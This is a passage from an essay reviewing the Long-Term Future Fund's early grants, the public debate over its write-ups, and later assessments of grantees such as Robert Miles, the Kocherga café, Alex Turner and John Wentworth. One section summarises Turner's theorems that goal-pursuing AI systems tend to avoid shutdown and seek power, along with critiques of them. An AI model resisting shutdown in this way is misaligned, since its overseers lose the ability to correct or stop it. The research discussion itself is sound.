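The write-ups raised at least some readers' opinion of the fund. One reader disagreed with some of the grants but thought significantly better of the fund because of the detail, especially in Habryka's write-ups. The commenter who objected to Lauren Lee's grant also became much more confident that the fund would find small projects that individual donors might miss. Neither said they would give more money, and no figures show whether anyone did.

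Publication also led to corrections. Habryka had credited Eli Tyre with running a conversation between two alignment researchers, and Tyre pointed out that he was one of several people who ran it. Habryka had also written that Anna Salamon was much less involved in CFAR's direction than before. After talking to her, he added a note that he was no longer sure. The note about Salamon mattered more, because the loss of early staff was one of Habryka's main doubts about a $150,000 grant.

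It is harder to tell whether the explanations improved applications. One commenter said they had taught him what sort of project he could propose to the fund. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that its November 2020 round attracted three times as many applications as the previous round, and twice as many high-quality ones. The share of high-quality applications therefore fell by a third. It should have risen if people had learned from the write-ups what to propose, although an influx of newcomers could have hidden the effect.

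### What the comments cost

One reader counted more than 180 comments on the April announcement, and Habryka even answered questions about grants that other managers had recommended.

The commenter who preferred Habryka's write-ups to GiveWell's thought he was poorly rewarded for them, because he had to defend each detailed explanation against trivial, uncharitable and sometimes rude comments. The commenter expected this to discourage him from writing more, and asked readers who valued openness, especially those who were not donors to the fund, to leave out unimportant questions, make the others easy to answer and avoid causing needless stress.

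Another commenter suspected that the harsh treatment of earlier grantmakers was part of the reason EA Funds had struggled to find qualified managers who were free to do the work. The commenter suggested that critics concentrate on advice for future grants and spend as much time on the grants they liked as on those they didn't. Spending equal time on both would give managers more balanced information. Concentrating on future grants is harder, because the grants a fund has already made are the best evidence of how its managers think.

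Another commenter compared the critics to a parent who, when their grown-up child finally phones, complains that the child never calls. The commenter predicted that such comments would make people somewhat less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to discuss those reasons with readers. Applicants might also refuse to let managers discuss them in public.

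Lee's case shows why applicants might leave out weaknesses that a manager would want to know about. The announcement quoted her application at length, including some personal goals she had listed among the possible results of the grant. An anonymous commenter ridiculed one of these goals without mentioning the health problem behind it, and the commenter who objected to her grant used another as evidence against her.

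#### How critics should write

One reader, who hoped to apply for a grant himself, did not want gentler comments. He argued that nobody improves without criticism, and that the managers should learn to value even feedback given in bad faith because the quality of their decisions would often depend on how much feedback they received. Someone replied that a post with over 100 comments probably lacked good feedback, not feedback in general.

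Another suggestion was that critics should state the rule they wanted the fund to follow. Someone who disliked a grant to a manager's friend, for example, could propose that managers withdraw from decisions about their friends. This makes a comment less personal and gives the managers something to adopt. Habryka agreed that the discussion should end in policies, but he didn't want to silence people who had a strong reaction they couldn't yet turn into a proposal.

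When a commenter objected that people should think before they post, Habryka clarified that critics could first say what they had observed and then how they felt about it. They could stop there if they had no more to say, but they shouldn't jump straight to a judgement or a demand. The commenter found this much clearer than Habryka's first comment, but still thought people should not act on immediate feelings about sensitive topics.

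One reader thought the worst thing about the anonymous commenter's mockery was that it hid its argument. A comment that merely makes a grant sound silly gives the managers no claim to answer. A clear argument mattered more than politeness in making a comment useful to them.

#### Paying somebody to answer

One commenter proposed that the fund should always publish detailed reports and pay a manager to answer questions about them, which would make answering a duty rather than a favour. Habryka said the pay would make little difference to anyone on the team except perhaps Zhu, since the others already gave up most of what they could earn to work for the movement. Another commenter pointed out that a later manager might need the money more.

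If answering questions were part of a paid job, the fund could hire someone else when the first person ran out of time, rather than rely on one volunteer. The managers don't seem to have adopted the idea that year, and the detailed explanations still depended largely on Habryka's free time.

### Shorter explanations from November 2019

After the April discussion died down, a commenter asked Habryka whether he could keep writing and answering this much. He replied that he had complicated thoughts, but was quite happy with the reception and thought the conversations had turned out well. He was short of time and put off a fuller answer until the next set of write-ups.

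The next round, in August, still included long explanations, among them Habryka's detailed assessment of Joar Skalse's paper on mesa-optimisers. But for the Long-Term Future Fund's November announcement, Habryka wrote all the explanations himself and kept them short because the managers were busy with a restructuring and other work. He still planned to publish fuller ones.

In January 2020, Ben West asked for more detail on how the managers would judge whether a grant for fiction had succeeded. Habryka replied that he had been meaning to write about this for a while and had set aside time in February.

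The fuller reasons for the November grants had still not appeared by the April 2020 report. Habryka explained that the pandemic had disrupted many of his plans. He had also become less excited about how much good additional work on the fund could do, for several reasons he hoped to explain later, and had decided to spend less time on it. He thought there was only about a 40 per cent chance that he would write longer explanations for either that round or the next one. The fund's page for the November round has only the short versions, and it is unclear whether he ever finished the longer ones.

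| Round | Explanations | Written by Habryka | Written by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| November 2019 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| April 2020 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Habryka's own explanations in April 2020 were short. He recommended $40,000 for Tushant Jha, who wanted to work on AI alignment and long-term strategy. He based the recommendation mostly on strong references and a few conversations, and admitted that Jha had published little. These reasons were as hard for an outsider to check as those for many grants a year earlier, but he was clear about what he had relied on.

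But some of his colleagues were now writing more. Toner explained why MIRI was hard to evaluate, partly because it had decided to keep much of its research private, and then gave the evidence that had persuaded her to support it. Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the fund, estimated a 35 per cent chance that a planned encyclopedia of effective altruism would be well maintained in the longer term, and thought that was high enough to justify a $17,000 grant. Adam Gleave, who joined the team after a trial in that round, warned that a test of whether language models could predict people's moral judgements might lead researchers to believe wrongly that they had solved a problem.

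These explanations took months to reach some readers. The fund dates the payout 15 April, but the report did not appear on the EA Forum until 18 September. The report also gives the wrong total in its headline, which says $488,350, while the twelve grants listed add up to $552,900.

### Whether criticism caused the change

Habryka said he wrote less because of lack of time, the restructuring, the pandemic and his declining enthusiasm for the fund. He didn't blame the commenters. The order of events also doesn't give much support to the readers who had warned that harsh criticism would lead to less openness. Habryka said after the discussion that he was happy with it, and he wrote at length again in August. If the comments had made him write less, the August write-ups should have been shorter too.

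Criticism could still have contributed indirectly. Readers had complained that some of the April grants didn't belong in the fund, and a discussion of its scope later took up some of the managers' time. But CEA had its own doubts about scope when it refused to pay Lee's grant, so the discussion might have happened without the complaints. The comments could also have been among Habryka's unexplained reasons for losing enthusiasm, though this is only a guess.

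The prediction about recruitment is also unproven. Gleave joined within a year of the April discussion, so the criticism didn't deter everyone, but nobody knows how many people would have been willing to join if readers had criticized the fund less.

### The fund after 2020

Habryka stayed involved for some time after he cut back, and he posted the report on the November 2020 round. In that round, the Long-Term Future Fund supported ten projects with up to $355,000 and made a separate grant of up to $150,000. It still published recommendations for its April 2023 round, but its managers later decided to close the fund.

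## What the grants produced

By 2021, everyone funded in the new team's first two rounds had had at least two years to produce something. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked for the results. Ozzie Gooen had suggested the project, as the two were exploring whether outsiders could evaluate more of the movement's work. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done it.

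### The 2021 review

He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for information on each grant. He consulted few other people, partly to save time and partly to see how much he could learn from public information. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something about as valuable.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
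| About as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He didn't want to judge projects that people had told him about without expecting an evaluation. Gooen had received $90,000 in these two rounds, but Sempere didn't say which five grants he had excluded.

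Only five of the 28 grants funded individuals to do alignment research or to study towards it, and he published no separate totals for them. The table is therefore mostly evidence about organisations, forecasting and community projects. He said individuals with a research direction had mostly done visibly well. The others seemed to him to have had vaguer plans, though he admitted he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed.

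He wrote that a "30 to 40% success rate" felt disappointing but might be right for a fund practising hits-based giving. He didn't explain how he got that rate, and his table supports several other figures.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 of 23 | 26% |
| The same, ignoring grants with little information | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| As expected or better, by money | $325,750 of $803,650 | 41% |
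| As expected or better | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| As expected or better, ignoring grants with little information | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| As expected or better, if all six grants with little information succeeded | 17 of 23 | 74% |

If he was right about the 17 grants he could judge, between 48 and 74 per cent of the 23 did at least as well as expected. Including the five grants he left out widens the range to 39–79 per cent. His own figure is below 48 per cent, so he may have counted only the grants that beat expectations, or measured the share of dollars rather than of grants.

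None of these rates measures how much good the grants did, because a grant that falls short of high expectations can still achieve more than one that beats low expectations. If impact is as heavy-tailed as Habryka believed, a single grant in any row of the first table could have done more good than all the others combined.

Sempere also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. He suggested that people could start a project for free, show they were good at it and get paid later. He thought this had drawbacks but didn't list them. This approach favours people who can afford to work for free. It also makes the fund's contribution harder to judge, because someone already doing the work unpaid might have carried on without a grant.

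Many grantees had little about them online, but this didn't always mean they had failed. Follow-up on some of them turned up work that was unpublished or hard to find.

He wrote an assessment of each grantee but kept the full document private, showing it to some of the fund's managers. He expected some people to find a public verdict unfair, stressful or intrusive. Researchers with nothing to show for a grant might already feel bad, and a negative review might lead others to treat them worse, though he thought most of these researchers had taken a reasonable risk. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could do a grantee a lot of harm. He published only the assessments of Robert Miles's videos and the Moscow community centre, as examples.

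### Miles's audience and the Moscow café

When Miles received his $39,000 grant in April 2019, the videos on his channel averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, for a total of 963,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming Miles received a grant every year. With two grants of $39,000, the cost would be about 8 cents a view.

Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and probably some advertising revenue, so the fund was only partly responsible for the videos. Sempere thought the videos would be cheap even at 30 cents a view, and rated the grant more successful than expected.

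Miles had a channel before the grant and would probably have made some of these videos without it. If he would have made half of them anyway, with the same audiences, the fund paid about 16 cents per additional view. That is still cheap, but Sempere thought the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors, or changed how society thinks about AI, effects that were uncertain and hard to measure.

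There is some anecdotal evidence that the grants produced researchers. In the discussion under Nicolae's *Review of Past Grants* (2024), one participant said they knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written as she stepped down as the fund's chair, Asya Bergal named Miles among seven grantees who stood out to her as "great". Later that year the fund gave him $121,575 for another year of videos and podcasts.

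Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran the Kocherga café in Moscow, is one of the few grant recipients who have said what the money changed. He told Sempere that the $50,000 had kept the café running until 2020, and that it had then become financially independent. By 2021 it had moved its events online and was holding 8 to 12 a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations.

That is close to its attendance before the grant. The team had asked for money to expand, but the main result Matyuhin described was that Kocherga survived. That result also suggests Habryka was wrong to call the café self-sustaining in 2019. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, and thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years before.

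### Alex Turner's papers

Of the people the fund paid for alignment research in 2019, Turner had the most conventional academic success. NeurIPS accepted his paper *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* in 2020. Earlier tests of his method for avoiding side effects had used tiny grid worlds. The paper tested it in a larger and more chaotic game, where a program controlled a piece and scored points for destroying red dots and finishing the level. The game also contained fragile green patterns, which the program had no instructions to preserve. When Turner penalised the program for changing its ability to achieve one randomly generated extra goal, it mostly avoided damaging the patterns.

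He then tried to prove an old argument that an AI might seek power whatever its designers had asked for, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner and colleagues, proves a version of this for systems that pursue a goal perfectly.

Suppose a system can accept shutdown or carry on, and carrying on lets it reach any of three other final outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. Shutdown comes first in six of them, so in the other 18, or 75 per cent, the system does better by carrying on. The theorems extend this kind of counting to many environments with suitable symmetries, including many in which someone can switch the system off.

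NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, as it had the earlier paper on side effects. Only a small share of accepted papers receive one. A follow-up in 2022 extended the result to systems that don't pursue their goals perfectly.

One weakness of the counting argument is that it treats every goal alike, although training makes some goals much more likely than others. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that power-seeking theorems do not establish what the case for existential risk from AI needs.

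In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner wrote that he should have stopped working on side effects and power-seeking much earlier. He had continued partly because it felt good to prove new theorems, whether or not they mattered for alignment. He was still proud of the research, but called his side-effects method "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI with the full range of human abilities).

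A commenter agreed that such methods were not very useful, but thought the power-seeking research was, and asked why Turner wished he had stopped it sooner. Turner replied that it was better than nothing, but he couldn't imagine anyone looking back and saying it had been essential to solving alignment. The commenter thought someone might, because others could build on the theory to design systems with no incentive to seek power. The commenter had also often recommended the paper to researchers at DeepMind, and thought a formal NeurIPS paper suited them much better than the older, informal arguments.

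By 2024 he was even more critical, and sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper because readers might think it predicted how trained systems behave. He thought its follow-up was better for explaining the danger to other machine learning researchers.

In September 2020, Habryka was still sceptical of research on side effects but substantially more open to it because of Turner's results, according to an assessment he quoted in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. Turner's own account supports Habryka's original doubt about the method more than his later view.

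His bet on Turner as a researcher did better. After his doctorate, Turner helped develop steering vectors, which change what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal activity as it runs. For instance, adding the difference between the model's activity for "Love" and for "Hate" makes its text more positive. *Alex Turner*, a profile from MATS, a programme in which he trains new alignment researchers, calls the technique a staple and lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

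### What the fund changed for Turner

The $30,000 grant from April 2019 does not account for all of this. Before the fund paid him anything, Turner already had a doctoral place, was earning a living by teaching, and had committed himself to alignment. He recalled thinking in 2018 that he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. This gave him the courage to find an adviser who would let him work on AI safety, whatever happened to his funding.

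The grant more likely bought him time. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Adam Gleave, who became a manager in 2020, valued extra money for doctoral students by the working time it would buy. He guessed that $20,000 a year would buy 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very glad to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, slightly in favour at $100 and inclined to refuse at $200.

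If teaching would have taken Turner 20 hours a week for three ten-week terms, the grant bought 600 extra hours of research at $50 an hour, a good price by Gleave's standard. It bought much less if he would otherwise have found a fellowship.

Gleave also doubted that such grants often change careers. Most talented researchers can get a doctorate funded some other way, so he expected that the fund had usually just helped people start sooner.

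The fund gave Turner two more grants of $30,000 before he finished. The ARM Fund, a separate fund for AI risk that some of the managers also worked on, lists a $220,000 stipend for a year of his research, awarded in January 2023, in *Alexander Turner*. It justifies the amount partly by what he could have earned in the private sector. Earlier, his alternative to a grant had been teaching students.

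### John Wentworth and natural abstractions

Wentworth built on his theory of what makes a good summary to propose the natural abstraction hypothesis, the larger claim that some ways of summarising the world are natural enough that very different minds will arrive at them. An AI that learns to predict the world well might therefore form much the same concepts as people.

If this is true, part of the alignment problem may be easier than it looks. Wentworth argued in "Alignment By Default" that a trained AI had a non-negligible chance of picking up such concepts, and even ending up aligned, without any special effort. If the hypothesis is false, an AI could do well in training with concepts that match human ones only in familiar situations.

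In 2021 the fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to build tools for testing the hypothesis. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. In the fund's May 2021 report, Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at MIRI, called "Alignment By Default" his favourite of Wentworth's posts. He added that the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski (not the grantee Daniel Demski) were also very positive about the work.

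Hubinger would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't found the new project exciting. He wanted researchers who had proved themselves to have something like tenure, so that they could follow ideas others doubted. This partly provided the longer support that a one-year grant can't offer. In a later round, the managers recommended that a private funder give Wentworth another $50,000.

These opinions are good evidence that Wentworth influenced other researchers, but not that his hypothesis is true. The 2021 grant was for testing the hypothesis, and Hubinger didn't expect the results to do much to change his view of alignment by default. The people who approved of the work also belonged to the small group most interested in this kind of theory.

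The fund probably made more difference to Wentworth than to Turner, because Wentworth worked independently and had no university stipend. But he had been posting his ideas before the first grant, and admirers at MIRI could have helped him find another funder. He fits the pattern Sempere described of people doing the work first and getting paid for it later.

Turner's and Wentworth's results are also weak evidence of how the other eleven alignment grantees did. Their work is easy to track because they published a lot, and people who publish a lot are more likely to look successful.

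### Where other money was scarce

Tegan McCaslin's research on AI forecasting may depend more on the fund. She used her first two grants to write a report comparing bird and primate brains, and to draft another on whether evolution or deep learning produces mental abilities more efficiently. The fund's managers gave her another $80,401 in 2021, bringing her total to $150,401.

Daniel Eth, another guest manager, wrote in the fund's May 2021 report that few other people would do this work. He thought academics would probably dismiss it as too speculative, it crossed several fields, and hardly anyone in effective altruism was studying evolution to learn about AI. He liked her questions and methods, but thought both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions. He also thought her research had received less attention than its quality deserved, which he saw as a common problem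 for people working outside organisations.

AI Safety Camp also relied heavily on the fund, which Habryka called its "most central and reliable funder". Before the managers gave the camp another $85,000 in 2021, he surveyed some former participants and talked to others who had since done promising work. Some reported very large benefits, none had noticed serious harm, and all thought the camp was at worst a slightly less valuable use of their time than what they would otherwise have done.

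That comparison is more useful than asking people whether they enjoyed the camp. But Habryka contacted only some participants, and those who had since done promising work were more likely than the rest to speak well of the camp. He still worried that it gave people too little mentoring.

The fund's managers gave the note-taking company Roam Research $20,000 in November 2019 and told it to look for investors. Habryka later reported, in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2019 announcement, that Roam's founder had written to him that the company had raised its first round of investment. The founder attributed this partly to the financial security the grant had provided. A company that can attract investors soon after a $20,000 grant may not have needed it, though the money could have let Roam wait for a better offer.

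### Later reviews of the fund

A review of the whole fund would now mostly cover grants made after 2019. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) puts the Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime total at more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The 59 grants from 2017 to 2019 make up about 7 per cent of those grants and 8 per cent of the money.

Nicolae's 2024 post was about a later grant of $100,000, made in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of making an AI accept an off switch. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The manager who evaluated the application agreed the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said most early projects of this kind end the same way.

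Nicolae also complained about independent researchers who had not published papers. Publication is a poor test of conceptual work. By that test, the fund would get credit for Turner's paper on side effects, even though Turner later called its method pointless for advanced AI, but no credit for the forum posts that led the managers to rate Wentworth so highly.

The discussion under *Review of Past Grants* also showed how little anyone had evaluated the grants. A commenter who had examined EA Funds in 2022 reported that it had made hundreds of grants without publishing an assessment of any of them. Another commenter pointed to the 2021 review, which the first had not known about. Grantees sent progress reports every six months, but the fund used these mainly when people reapplied. One of its staff said the fund had commissioned some evaluations and been unhappy with the results.

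Gooen suggested spending 2 to 8 per cent of the fund's budget on evaluation, though he doubted that donors would like it. Two per cent of the $1.76 million granted in 2019 is about $35,000. At the $85 an hour used earlier for assessing applicants, this would have paid for more than eight hours of evaluation for each of the 49 grants.

Another commenter wanted the managers to say in advance which grants they were making in the hope of a rare, large success, because otherwise they could excuse any failure afterwards as a reasonable gamble. In the 2019 write-ups, the managers sometimes called a grant risky, but they rarely said how likely it was to succeed or how large a success would be.

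The fund's managers have defended it mainly by arguing that it filled a gap. Bergal wrote that it was one of the first grantmakers to give small sums to individuals. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024) makes a similar argument about researchers outside the large AI companies and people moving into the field. A grant is more likely to have changed what its recipient did if nobody else would have paid, but that doesn't show that the work was valuable. Both accounts also come from people who ran the fund.

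Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations about global catastrophic risks, according to its page *Effective Altruism Funds*. It didn't extend this conclusion to the fund's successor, which has new managers.

The fund's outgoing head gave much the same reason for not handing over the name. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) describes the track record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". By 2023, only Habryka remained from the original team of five. A later success is therefore weak evidence that the 2019 managers chose well, and vice versa.

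### Grantees and rejected applicants

None of these reviews compared grantees with applicants who had narrowly missed a grant. Without that comparison, one can easily credit the fund with work its grantees would have done anyway. A quick check of about 18 recipients of the fund's early-career grants found that at least 14 were doing relevant work. But the fund's managers had picked them for their ability and commitment, so many might have been doing that work without the money.

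An account by a researcher without a grant has the same limitation. *I'm leaving AI alignment* explains why an independent researcher gave up after losing his previous backer. He thought his results had not been good enough, and that he had not built relationships with people who could have recommended him to the fund's managers. His account alone can't show whether a grant would have kept him in the field or whether he would have left a year later anyway.

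A better test could have used the managers' scores to compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be similar on average, so later differences between them would be a reasonable estimate of what the grants changed. A lottery among the borderline applications would be better still, because only chance would determine who received a grant.

The 2019 rounds were too small to measure the effect of grants by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Suppose a grant raises the chance that someone is still working on AI safety three years later from 30 to 50 per cent. A study would need about 93 people with grants and 93 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. The fund made only 49 grants that year, and most were either not close to the cutoff or not for AI safety research.

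Some of the rejected applicants would also have found money elsewhere, as Lauren Lee did after CEA refused to pay her grant. Comparing them with grantees would correctly measure what the fund added, but would understate the effect of having funding rather than none. Researchers would need the rejected applicants' permission to follow them, and people who had left the field might be the least willing to reply.

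The fund later became large enough to attempt a study of who stayed in the field. According to Bergal, it received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them. Such a study would not measure the quality of these people's research, so someone would still have to read it.
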